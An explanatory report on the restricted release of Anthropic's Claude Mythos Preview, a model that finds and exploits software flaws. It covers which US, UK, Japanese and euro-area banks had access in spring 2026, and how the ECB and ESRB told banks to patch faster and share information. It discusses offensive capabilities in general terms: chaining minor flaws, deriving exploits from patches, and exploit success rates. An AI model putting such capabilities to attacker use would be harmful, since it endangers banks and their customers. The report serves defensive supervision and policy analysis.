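# Euro-area banks' lack of access to Claude Mythos Preview and the ECB's call for US banks to share their findings

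## Mythos, Project Glasswing and how the ECB supervises banks

In spring 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of mostly American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. The group included large US banks but no publicly known euro-area bank. In May the European Central Bank (ECB) told euro-area banks to strengthen their defences without the model and encouraged US banks to share what they had learned from it. Others in Europe argued that European banks needed the model itself.

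### Vulnerabilities, patches and disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that runs on billions of devices. When a customer opens a bank's website, the customer's device checks a certificate, a digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. The wolfSSL flaw allowed an attacker to forge certificates. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, says an attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to the customer.

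A flaw of this kind is a zero-day until a fix exists. The software's maintainers usually do not know about it, so they have had no days to repair it. The fix is a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. wolfSSL now has its patch, but a patch protects only those who install it. Banks have typically installed patches for minor flaws in slow cycles, and attackers can study a published patch to work out what it repairs. Frank Elderson, the official who speaks for the ECB on this subject, said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview of 13 May, that turning a patch into an attack used to take weeks and could take hours or less with Mythos Preview.

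Responsible disclosure means telling a software's maintainer about a flaw, and allowing time for a fix, before telling anyone else. By industry convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. In the wolfSSL case, Anthropic made the flaw and its effect public once a patch existed, but withheld the full technical analysis for some weeks more. The delay gives users time to update. Under this practice, a bank that learns of a serious flaw in widely used software cannot simply tell every other bank, because each additional recipient could leak the details.

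How a fix reaches a bank depends on who wrote the code. The maintainer of an operating system or open-source library writes the patch, and every bank that uses the software can install it. If a bank wrote the program for its own use, it has to find and repair the flaws itself.

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not set out to train as a hacking tool. Its security skills came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). Anthropic's security researchers published this technical account on launch day, after using the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were at least a decade old. The oldest was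 a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the bug.

The company was also worried about the model's ability to write exploits, which are working attacks that make use of a vulnerability. Writing one has traditionally taken rare expertise. Anthropic's researchers compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and found a complete, working exploit in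 the morning. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, which turned up the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings, cost less than $20,000.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named this ability as one of the main reasons for holding the model back. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to favour defenders in the end, as happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to see whether it crashes. Security researchers once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now rely on them heavily. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could gain an advantage during the transition if AI companies released such models carelessly.

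Anthropic therefore decided not to make the model generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less risky Claude Opus model. It also expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and a limited release would let defenders start repairing the most important systems before then.

Anthropic made the limited release through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, but the page does not name them.

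The terms were these:

- **Use.** Partners were to use the model for defensive work only, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected tasks such as searching code for vulnerabilities and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own organisation's systems to find the weak points.
- **Cost.** Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, a token being a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.
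- **Sharing.** Partners would exchange information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic itself promised to report publicly within 90 days, which meant by early July, on what it had learned and on those fixes that it could disclose.

Anthropic chose its partners for the reach of their software. A flaw in Windows, Linux or a Cisco router exposes everyone who runs it, so one repair at the source protects a great many organisations, European banks included. A bank is a different kind of participant, since much of what it can repair directly is its own. The launch page set out no criteria by which a bank could qualify, and the only people it invited to apply for the model were maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic did plan to draw up recommendations with leading security organisations, possibly including standards for regulated industries, and it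 suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work on this scale. (In October 2026 it announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a broader access programme for security professionals.)

Disclosure rules limited the promised sharing from the first day. At launch, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the researchers had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe only a handful. To avoid swamping maintainers with false alarms, it had human experts confirm each serious flaw before reporting it, which slowed the process further. For some of the flaws it could not yet discuss, the company published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document. The hash does not reveal the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can check that Anthropic already held it in April.

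### The ECB as a bank supervisor

The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area and, since 2014, has also supervised banks through an arm called ECB Banking Supervision. It directly supervises the banks that count as significant, "currently numbering 111" according to Elderson in another interview that the ECB published in May. National authorities supervise the smaller ones under its oversight. The number of significant banks changes slightly as banks merge, gain licences or lose them. One version of the ECB's *List of supervised banks* includes 110, and an earlier version 112.

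Some of these banks are subsidiaries of Wall Street firms such as JPMorgan Chase, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. A group can have a parent company in New York with access to Mythos Preview and a subsidiary in the euro area that the ECB supervises. The ECB's authority covers the subsidiary but not the parent's security work in the United States. This helps explain why the ECB, according to the Financial Times report that FStech relays, was "encouraging" US lenders to share their findings rather than ordering them to.

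Elderson is a member of the ECB's Executive Board, which runs the central bank's daily business, and Vice-Chair of its Supervisory Board, which plans and carries out the supervision of banks. He speaks about Mythos Preview as one of the most senior bank supervisors in Europe, but his interviews and speeches create no legal duties. The ECB's formal supervisory guides are not binding either. Binding obligations come from legislation and from decisions the ECB takes under it.

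For each significant bank, a Joint Supervisory Team combines what the ECB learns from routine contact, on-site inspections and comparisons across banks. Every year the ECB reviews each bank's capital, liquidity, business model and governance. Cyber risk has been a priority for several years. In 2024 the ECB ran a cyber stress test to see how 109 banks would respond to a severe attack and recover from it, and it examined 28 of them more closely. Elderson described the test in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave in Zurich on 3 June. The banks had plans in place, but the test exposed weaknesses at some, and by June 2026 the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings.

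Elderson treats software flaws as a banking matter because a bank with plenty of capital can still stop working. His example was the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023 criminals hit its New York branch with ransomware, software that locks computer systems until the victim pays. The attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

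### What DORA requires of a bank

The main legal basis for the ECB's demands is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. According to the EU's summary on EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the law aims to ensure that these firms can withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption to their IT.

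Under the full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a bank's management body bears ultimate responsibility for IT risk. It must set the security budget, and its members must keep their own knowledge up to date. The bank must look for cyber threats and vulnerabilities continuously, keep an inventory of its systems, and assess its oldest ones at least once a year. It needs staff who gather information on new vulnerabilities. It must also follow technological developments that could affect its security, including models like Mythos Preview, whether or not it can use them.

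DORA also requires a documented policy for patches. A bank must also record, test, assess and approve every change to its systems in a controlled way, because a hasty update can bring down a payment service. The two duties are harder to reconcile when patches arrive in large numbers, and Elderson's demand that banks fix even minor flaws right away adds to the difficulty.

Testing is the part of DORA closest to what Mythos Preview does. Each year a bank must test all the systems that support its critical functions, using methods that can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. At least every three years, banks that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists imitate real attackers against the bank's live systems. Significant banks must hire outside testers for these exercises. The law prescribes the tests and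 sets standards for the testers but leaves the choice of tools open, so a bank can meet its obligations with older AI models or without AI.

A significant bank must report major IT incidents to its national authority, which passes the report to the ECB immediately. Reporting a serious threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary. Banks must also have communication plans for responsibly disclosing major vulnerabilities to clients, business partners and, where appropriate, the public. DORA allows financial firms to exchange information on cyber threats within trusted communities, under rules that protect confidential data. The law therefore permits the kind of exchange that the ECB wanted, but does not require any bank, let alone a US bank, to take part.

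A bank remains responsible when it uses outside suppliers. Before signing a contract for an IT service, it must check the supplier and consider whether it is becoming too dependent on a single company. If the service supports critical functions, the bank also needs a plan to stop using it. A euro-area bank that obtained Mythos Preview would very likely have to apply the same checks to its contract with Anthropic.

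The ECB enforces DORA for significant banks. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and require a bank to correct its failings. It can also ask banks to submit plans by a deadline. According to a news report on Euronext, the ECB later sent the banks it supervises a letter giving them until 31 October to submit theirs, and it postponed a separate IT survey to free up resources.

None of this gives a bank or its supervisor a right to use a private company's model. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), an article in a French trade publication on AI, makes this point, and the law supports it. DORA places duties on financial firms and lets European authorities oversee technology suppliers they have designated as critical, by requesting information, inspecting premises and issuing recommendations. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to stop using such a supplier's service, but there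 is no power to order a supplier to provide one. ActuIA points out that American banks had no legal claim to Mythos Preview either, and that those with access had it because Anthropic chose to grant it.

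## Which banks had access by May 2026

Anthropic named only one bank, JPMorgan Chase, when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, and did not publish a full list of participants. Other public information about banks' access comes from bank executives, ministers, central bankers, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Executives are accountable for telling investors that their bank has the model, but anonymous sources may only be describing a plan, and several plans they described in April and May fell behind schedule.

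By 26 May, when the press was reporting that the ECB had summoned banks to an emergency meeting, the position was as follows:

| Banks | On the record | From anonymous sources | Access by 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: JPMorgan Chase | Anthropic named it on 7 April; its chief executive confirmed testing on 14 April | – | Yes |
| US: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY Mellon | Executives confirmed access on April earnings calls | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were testing the model | Yes |
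| US: Bank of America, Citigroup | No comment to reporters in April | Both were testing the model | Very probably |
| Japan: the three largest banks | Banks declined to comment | Access due around the end of May | Not yet |
| UK: large British banks | Anthropic promised access "in the next week" on 16 April; the Bank of England's governor said on 29 May that it had not happened | Access due within days or weeks (21 April) | No |
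| Euro area | The ECB said on 13 May that banks had no access | Access due within days or weeks (21 April) | No, apart from possible use through US parent companies |

### United States

JPMorgan Chase's access is the easiest to establish because both the bank and Anthropic confirmed it. A week after Anthropic named JPMorgan, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that it was testing Mythos (CIO Dive, 2026).

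Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), published on 13 April, cited unnamed sources who said Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model internally. The four banks declined to comment or gave no immediate response.

Two of them soon confirmed their access. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts that "we are permissioned on Claude Mythos Preview", and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said "We have the model". Both statements appear in Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026), dated 20 April. Executives at Bank of New York Mellon (BNY Mellon) also confirmed access on an earnings call, according to S&P Global (2026), though neither of the two April reports lists that bank.

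The evidence that Bank of America and Citigroup had access comes from anonymous sources. One person told Reuters that Citigroup was using the model for internal tests. A source also said that Bank of America had belonged to Project Glasswing since the start, which would make it one of the organisations Anthropic did not name. Two news outlets reported on both banks a week apart. Their sources may overlap, but the reports are very probably right.

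On 8 June Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the heads of six large banks. Her letter says that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America had "all indicated" that they had access (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). This makes the evidence look firmer than it is, because the letter's only source for the claim is the Reuters article of 20 April, in which neither Citigroup nor Bank of America itself says it has access. The sixth recipient was Wells Fargo, which Waters did not include among the banks with access.

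It is only partly clear how the banks other than JPMorgan got access. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. The executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. According to Insurance Journal, officials told them to take Mythos seriously and encouraged them to run it against their own systems. The officials did not describe any specific threat to the banks.

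Reports that four banks were testing the model followed within days of the Treasury meeting, but the attendance list only partly supports the idea that the meeting got them access. OODA Loop, summarising a Bloomberg report, lists the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as present and JPMorgan's Dimon as the only major bank chief who could not attend. Yet JPMorgan had the model, and Wells Fargo is not among the reported users. If Bank of America had been in the programme from the start, its admission did not depend on the meeting either. The officials' encouragement probably sped up access for some banks, but the reports do not establish whether the Treasury asked Anthropic to admit them, the banks applied, or Anthropic made the offer.

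The criteria were no clearer two months later. Regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important, meaning its failure could endanger the wider financial system. In her June letter, Waters asked the six banks what standards they had to meet, besides being systemically important, to join Project Glasswing.

Most American banks, like their European competitors, did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the banks without it questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and a source told Reuters that the matter was likely to be raised with the Treasury.

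### United Kingdom

British banks received the most definite promise. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, told Bloomberg Television that the model would reach UK financial institutions "in the very near term, in the next week", or by about 23 April (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks seeking access at the time, according to O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

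The deadline passed without any announcement that the banks had the model. When S&P Global asked in May whether any UK bank had access, the Bank of England and Standard Chartered declined to comment, and Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest did not respond. On 29 May the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in an interview that UK banks still lacked access: "It hasn't happened yet" (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026). He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the process with the US administration was holding this up.

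The British government was in a better position than the banks because its AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, had tested Mythos by 15 April. The institute found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. British officials learned from the tests how dangerous the model was in general, but Barclays and Lloyds could not learn from them which flaws it would find in their own code.

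Bailey's statement may also have had exceptions. In July an AI adviser to the British government said that a very small number of banks in Britain, mainly the UK operations of US lenders, had received access. The report, carried by Euronext, doesn't give the date they received it, so it is unclear whether any of them had the model in May.

### Japan

Japan's three largest banking groups, Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, came into the story on 12 May, when Bessent visited Tokyo. He met the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who afterwards said that Japan would set up a public-private working group on the risks that Mythos posed to its financial system. The news that the banks would get the model came from the press the next day, and the accounts differed:

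- A person with direct knowledge of the matter expected access in about two weeks, according to Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*. The three groups declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond.
- The Nikkei, a Japanese business daily, reported that access could come as soon as the end of May and that Bessent had probably told the banks so himself. Bridge (2026), in *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month*, relayed the report, which said that no Japanese company had received the model before.
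- Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) was more cautious. In this version the banks were still working to gain access, and the American side had signalled only that it would consider the request positively.

On 26 May, two weeks after Bessent's visit, the banks still did not have the model. Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026) reported on 29 May that the three banks were about to receive a comparable model from OpenAI but were still only aiming to get Mythos.

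On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access. According to the transcript, the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Bessent had told her "about two weeks". The timetable in earlier press reports therefore reflected a real commitment from the US government, though it slipped by about a week. Katayama was not troubled by the delay, remarking that "about two weeks" often means three or four in practice. She would not say how many institutions were involved or whether they included the three largest banks, because the contracts were between private companies. Preparations to use the model were under way, but she had not heard when testing would start.

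The US Treasury Secretary's commitment to Japan was about a week late, while Anthropic's commitment to Britain was more than a month overdue when Bailey spoke.

### The euro area

No one at Anthropic made euro-area banks a public promise like the one White made to British banks. On 20 April several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution with access. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said that "everyone is trying to gain access", but he also thought it right to limit access for now.

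A day later, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic would soon provide the model to European banks. One expected this within days. Another thought it might take days or weeks, because Anthropic first had to check that it could extend access securely, and said the company aimed to include both European and UK banks. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The report may well have been right about the company's intentions, given what White had said on television five days earlier, but it was weak evidence of when banks would get access.

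Euro-area banks still had no access as of 8 May, a source told S&P Global. Earlier that month, ECB president Christine Lagarde had said the central bank was at a disadvantage in studying defences against Mythos-guided attacks because it lacked the model. ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, was talking to selected technology suppliers that did have access so that it could put protective measures in place immediately. The Swiss bank UBS was also relying on contact with technology partners that were testing the model. Through such contacts, a bank could get warnings and fixes for the software it bought, but it could not run Mythos on its own systems.

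Frank Elderson said in an ECB interview on 13 May that euro-area banks did not have access to the model, and that only "a limited number of organisations in the United States" did. He argued that this was no excuse for inaction. His account of the banks matches the other evidence, but access was slightly wider than he described, since the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

In press coverage of Elderson's interview, Burger and Becker wrote that the access gap could widen for Europe because Japan's three largest banks would probably get clearance in about two weeks. Elderson did not mention Japan. Japanese banks, like euro-area banks, were still waiting for the model on the day he spoke and on 26 May.

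There is little public evidence about euro-area banks' access on 26 May. longform.social's *ECB warns banks of new AI risks* (2026), a short summary of a Financial Times report, says that many European banks lacked access, which is a looser claim than Elderson's. The summary names no bank that had gained access since he spoke, and "many" may just be cautious wording.

### Euro-area subsidiaries of US banks

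Elderson's statement needs qualifying because the ECB also supervises euro-area subsidiaries of American groups such as JPMorgan Chase, and much of their software may come from their parents. If a group runs the same payment or trading program in New York and Frankfurt, a flaw that the parent finds and fixes with Mythos can disappear from both.

It is uncertain whether this happened in the spring. When the American executives confirmed access on their April earnings calls, they did not specify which subsidiaries or systems the tests covered. It is also unclear whether staff in the euro area could use the model themselves. The later report that access in Britain had gone mainly to the local operations of US lenders makes it more plausible that European subsidiaries benefited too, but it is not evidence about the euro area.

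The exception is small compared with the whole banking system. Subsidiaries of groups from outside the EU held 10.22% of EU banking assets in December 2025, according to the European Banking Authority's *The EBA reports growing market share of third-country bank subsidiaries*, and the few American groups with Mythos accounted for only part of that share.

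## The ECB's view that banks must act without the model and share what they know

Most of the euro area's large banks had no date for getting access to Mythos Preview, and the ECB told them not to wait for it. Elderson gave the reasons on 13 May, in the last answer of a long interview mainly about capital rules, supervisory procedures and private credit. The ECB kept to most of that reasoning for the next six months. Its appeal to US banks to share their findings began as a passing remark. Within two weeks the ECB was publicly expressing hope that they would, but it never made this one of its formal demands.

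### The argument of 13 May

Elderson called the model a "game-changer in cybersecurity", adding that this was the ECB's understanding at the time. In the ECB interview, he named three ways it went beyond earlier tools, each of which undermines a habit banks had relied on.

The model finds and exploits vulnerabilities on its own, at a speed and scale not seen before. Old software often seems safe because nobody has had time to examine it closely. The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD shows that this offers little protection once searching for bugs takes little effort.

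Claude Mythos Preview can also combine seemingly minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, which used to take a team of experts several days. One flaw might let an intruder onto an unimportant server, a second might reveal a password stored there, and a third might turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. A bank that ranks flaws one at a time would give all three low priority.

The last of the three abilities, turning a patch into an attack within hours, makes slow patching cycles dangerous.

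Elderson said it was uncertain how long such capabilities would take to spread, but that the time was "likely short, maybe even very short". He gave no date or evidence for this estimate. He also told banks to expect even more capable models in quick succession, so a defence built around Mythos Preview alone would soon be out of date.

He brought up access only at this point, regretting that euro-area banks lacked it and saying that this made it "even more critical" for them to act. He did not explain why, but his reasoning was presumably that a bank without the model cannot use it to look for its own flaws before attackers do. It will face the same attackers at the same time as banks that have the model, but with more undiscovered flaws in its systems. It therefore has to use the time that remains to make those flaws less dangerous.

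Elderson therefore told banks to search harder for vulnerabilities, including minor ones, with the AI tools they already had. They were to fix minor flaws right away instead of leaving them for a later cycle, and to update their resilience plans for a higher probability of severe disruption, including attacks on other infrastructure that banks depend on. He set no deadline and let each bank act according to its own risks, within DORA. Banks could start on all of this without Mythos Preview, so he could say that lack of access was no excuse.

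### How the request to US banks grew

In May Elderson also told banks to seek information from EU and national cybersecurity authorities, such as CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks. He added that the shifting priorities of other banks, "especially those with access to Mythos", might provide valuable insights.

That was advice to euro-area banks about whom to watch, not a request to American banks. The word "priorities" also suggests a limited kind of exchange. If a bank with the model suddenly speeds up the replacement of a certain type of system, its competitors can infer that such systems may be vulnerable without learning which flaw it found. Sharing of this kind would not conflict with responsible disclosure.

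Within two weeks the ECB had called the banks to a meeting on Tuesday 26 May. The ECB meets banks regularly, but a meeting called at short notice on a single subject is fairly rare, according to the Financial Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, which included an interview with Elderson before the meeting. He said the meeting was meant to hear the banks' own assessments, let them share experiences and underline how important the issue was. The ECB had been raising most of these security problems with banks for years, he said, but they now had to be dealt with much faster.

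The request is clearest in the Financial Times interview, where Elderson hoped that the US banks attending would tell their euro-area counterparts what they had learned from testing the model. The newspaper described the ECB's plans more strongly, writing that the supervisor would be "urging" US banks to share information, while FStech later wrote "encouraging". Both the hope and the urging are the Financial Times's paraphrase. In its direct quotes, Elderson speaks only of creating an opportunity for banks to share experiences.

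The difference matters because the ECB had little leverage. Its authority covered only the euro-area subsidiaries, and the teams testing the model probably worked for the parent banks. The ECB also couldn't point to a similar request from the parents' own supervisors. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported three days after the meeting that US regulators had set no formal expectations on the subject.

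Elderson briefly described the meeting in his Zurich speech of 3 June. The ECB had brought supervised banks together to discuss what the new models meant for their resilience and what practical steps they should take. He did not say whether any US bank had shared anything.

### Thirty minutes from patch to attack

Elderson also illustrated the case for haste. When a big software provider issues a patch, he told the Financial Times, it seems possible to work out the underlying vulnerability "not in weeks but maybe in 30 minutes".

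Attackers have long compared programs before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and often what kind it was. The attackers then write an exploit and use it against organisations that have not yet installed the patch. The comparison is quick, but understanding the change and writing a working exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks. A model that does this work removes most of the delay.

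Elderson hedged the figure with "it seems" and "maybe", and he named no test or source. About eleven days earlier he had spoken of hours "or even faster", and in Zurich he spoke only of "unprecedented speed". FStech dropped much of this caution when it introduced the quotation, writing that vulnerabilities could now be identified and exploited within minutes. The figure is best read as a supervisor's rough impression of what the model can do, not as a measurement of how fast criminals were working in May 2026.

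The argument holds for a bank that takes days to install patches even if Elderson's half-hour figure is wrong. Suppose a bank installs routine patches once a month, so the average patch waits about 15 days. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, the bank will usually patch in time. If they need 30 minutes, it is open to attack for nearly all of those 15 days. Now suppose the bank cuts the wait to two days. It is exposed for 47.5 hours if the exploit takes 30 minutes to build, and for 43 hours if it takes five hours.

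He concluded that banks needed processes to apply patches "much faster than what is now seen as market practice". He did not say how fast, and no large bank could test and install a patch across its systems in half an hour. Faster patching shortens the exposure but does not end it, so a bank also needs other defences until the patch is installed, such as taking a vulnerable system off the internet or watching it closely for intruders.

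This part of the argument applies equally to banks that have the model. JPMorgan Chase has to install Microsoft's patches just as Deutsche Bank does, and Mythos Preview does not install them for either bank. Project Glasswing adds to the work, because each flaw its partners repair in common software produces another patch, and each patch gives attackers another clue. Euro-area banks outside the programme still had to prepare for these patches and the attacks they could prompt.

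### From the Zurich speech to the July letter

Elderson gave the Zurich speech at a conference hosted by Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that had confirmed access to Mythos Preview. He called for more information sharing across the whole financial system. He argued that many of the threats were similar, which made the timely exchange of information on vulnerabilities, incidents and countermeasures "a cornerstone of collective resilience". He did not repeat his hope about US banks or mention the access gap.

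Elderson also argued in the speech that strong defences had raised the cost of attacking a bank, and that many criminals had moved on to less prepared sectors. He expected the new models to reverse this by cutting the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, "possibly by orders of magnitude". He cited evidence that they might work even against defences once considered state of the art. Some banks were still poorly prepared, he said, and smaller banks might struggle to find the money, but he did not accept that as a reason for inaction either. He said a letter to all the banks' chief executives would follow.

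On 7 July the ECB published the letter, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning on the same subject. The ESRB monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, and the ECB's president chairs it. The ESRB had adopted the warning on 25 June, but the warning already refers to the deadline in the ECB's letter, so the two bodies evidently coordinated.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is general and sets no deadline of its own. The ESRB calls on operators of payment systems and other market infrastructure to review their cybersecurity thoroughly. It also wants supervisors to take the new risks into account and make sure that banks' boards are committed to dealing with them. The ESRB will reassess the situation every quarter. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities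 markets backed the warning. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), they began working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of financial firms.

The ESRB was franker than Elderson about the tension between patching fast and testing patches first. It warned that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and testing less, which risks outages. In his speech, Elderson mentioned one such outage, in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers across many industries.

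Demands with a date attached came in the ECB's letter. Claudia Buch chairs the Supervisory Board, with Elderson as her deputy. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told the chief executive of each significant bank to assess the new threats without delay and to send the bank's Joint Supervisory Team an action plan by 31 October 2026. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who was responsible and when each would be finished. Banks also had to deal promptly with weaknesses that the ECB had already found in inspections and in the 2024 stress test. An annex lists six areas for the plan to cover, four for the short term and two for the longer term:

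- **Exposed systems.** Banks should know what hardware and software they have, including open-source components, and protect whatever faces the internet first.
- **Patching.** They should prepare for more frequent and more numerous patches, with enough staff and with emergency procedures that keep services stable. Contracts with IT suppliers should reflect this.
- **Detection.** They should monitor logs and network traffic more closely for signs of intrusion.
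- **Governance and suppliers.** Management should check that budgets and staffing are sufficient, and that suppliers are ready for faster patching too.
- **Defence in depth.** Banks should assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. They should divide their networks into separate segments and replace outdated systems, or shield those they cannot replace.
- **Recovery and information sharing.** They should rehearse fast, large-scale attacks, including ones that use zero-days, and take part in secure arrangements for exchanging sensitive cyber information.

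Banks had to address these areas, but Buch offered the specific measures within them "for consideration". The ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting other supervisory work case by case.

The letter is more cautious than the May interview in two respects. Elderson had told banks to use existing AI tools to search for flaws. Buch wrote that such tools could complement vulnerability scanning "where appropriate", once a bank had assessed their risks and put human oversight in place. Elderson had also wanted minor flaws fixed right away. Buch did not repeat this, and asked banks to fix flaws in order of risk, starting with the systems most exposed to the outside. Her approach is easier to reconcile with the ESRB's concern about too many patches at once, but it gives banks less reason to worry about small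 flaws that a model could combine.

The letter mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic. Buch described a long-term shift that was not "tied to any single tool", so the access gap is not part of her reasoning. She recommended that institutions exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats, defences and repairs through existing trusted arrangements, but she did not ask US banks to share their findings. The annex also refers to advisories from FS-ISAC, an industry body through which financial firms exchange information on cyber threats.

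Between May and July, the ECB became more precise about what banks should share but vaguer about who should share it. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the letter also went to the European units of the American groups JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Those units had to submit plans that covered information sharing, but the letter did not oblige them to include anything their parents had learned from Mythos Preview.

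Later statements moved further from the original request. In September, Elderson (2026), in *Fireside chat*, cited Mythos as a reason for banks to invest heavily in cyber resilience and argued that such investment is easier for larger banks. He did not mention US banks' findings. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, lists "sharing information" as one of the supervisor's own tasks. By then the ECB was assessing the action plans and intended to pass on good practices to the industry. If a US subsidiary had described lessons from the model in its plan, the ECB could have shared them with other banks this way, in general terms and at least five months after the May meeting.

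### Does lack of access make action more urgent?

Elderson's inference depends on attackers getting comparable tools before euro-area banks can find and fix their own flaws. If attackers never got such tools, a bank without Mythos Preview would lack a useful tool but would be in no greater danger than before.

He sounded more certain about this than he was, telling the Financial Times only that "malicious actors might have access to this technology soon". The ESRB considered it likely that they would "eventually" get comparable models through leaks, theft, independent development or open access but, like him, gave no date.

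According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the warning, similar models were nevertheless likely to follow soon, because the hacking skills were a by-product of better coding. A model trained specifically to find flaws could be better still. By then OpenAI had already announced a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which showed that a second developer had caught up within months. It too was available only to selected users, so the announcement did not show that criminals had the same capability.

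Uncertainty about when Mythos-class attacks will come weakens the ECB's case only slightly. Most of what it asked for also helps against ordinary attackers, and DORA already required much of it. A bank that modernised its systems in 2026 and then faced no such attack for three years would have spent the money early, but hardly wasted it. Rushed patching is the exception, because a mistake can cause the outage the bank is trying to prevent.

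Banks could do some of this with weaker tools. Dividing up a network, restoring systems from backups and watching for intruders don't require Mythos Preview, and they help against flaws that nobody at the bank has found. Elderson's inference is sound for these measures, because the less a bank knows about its own flaws, the more it needs defences that work without that knowledge.

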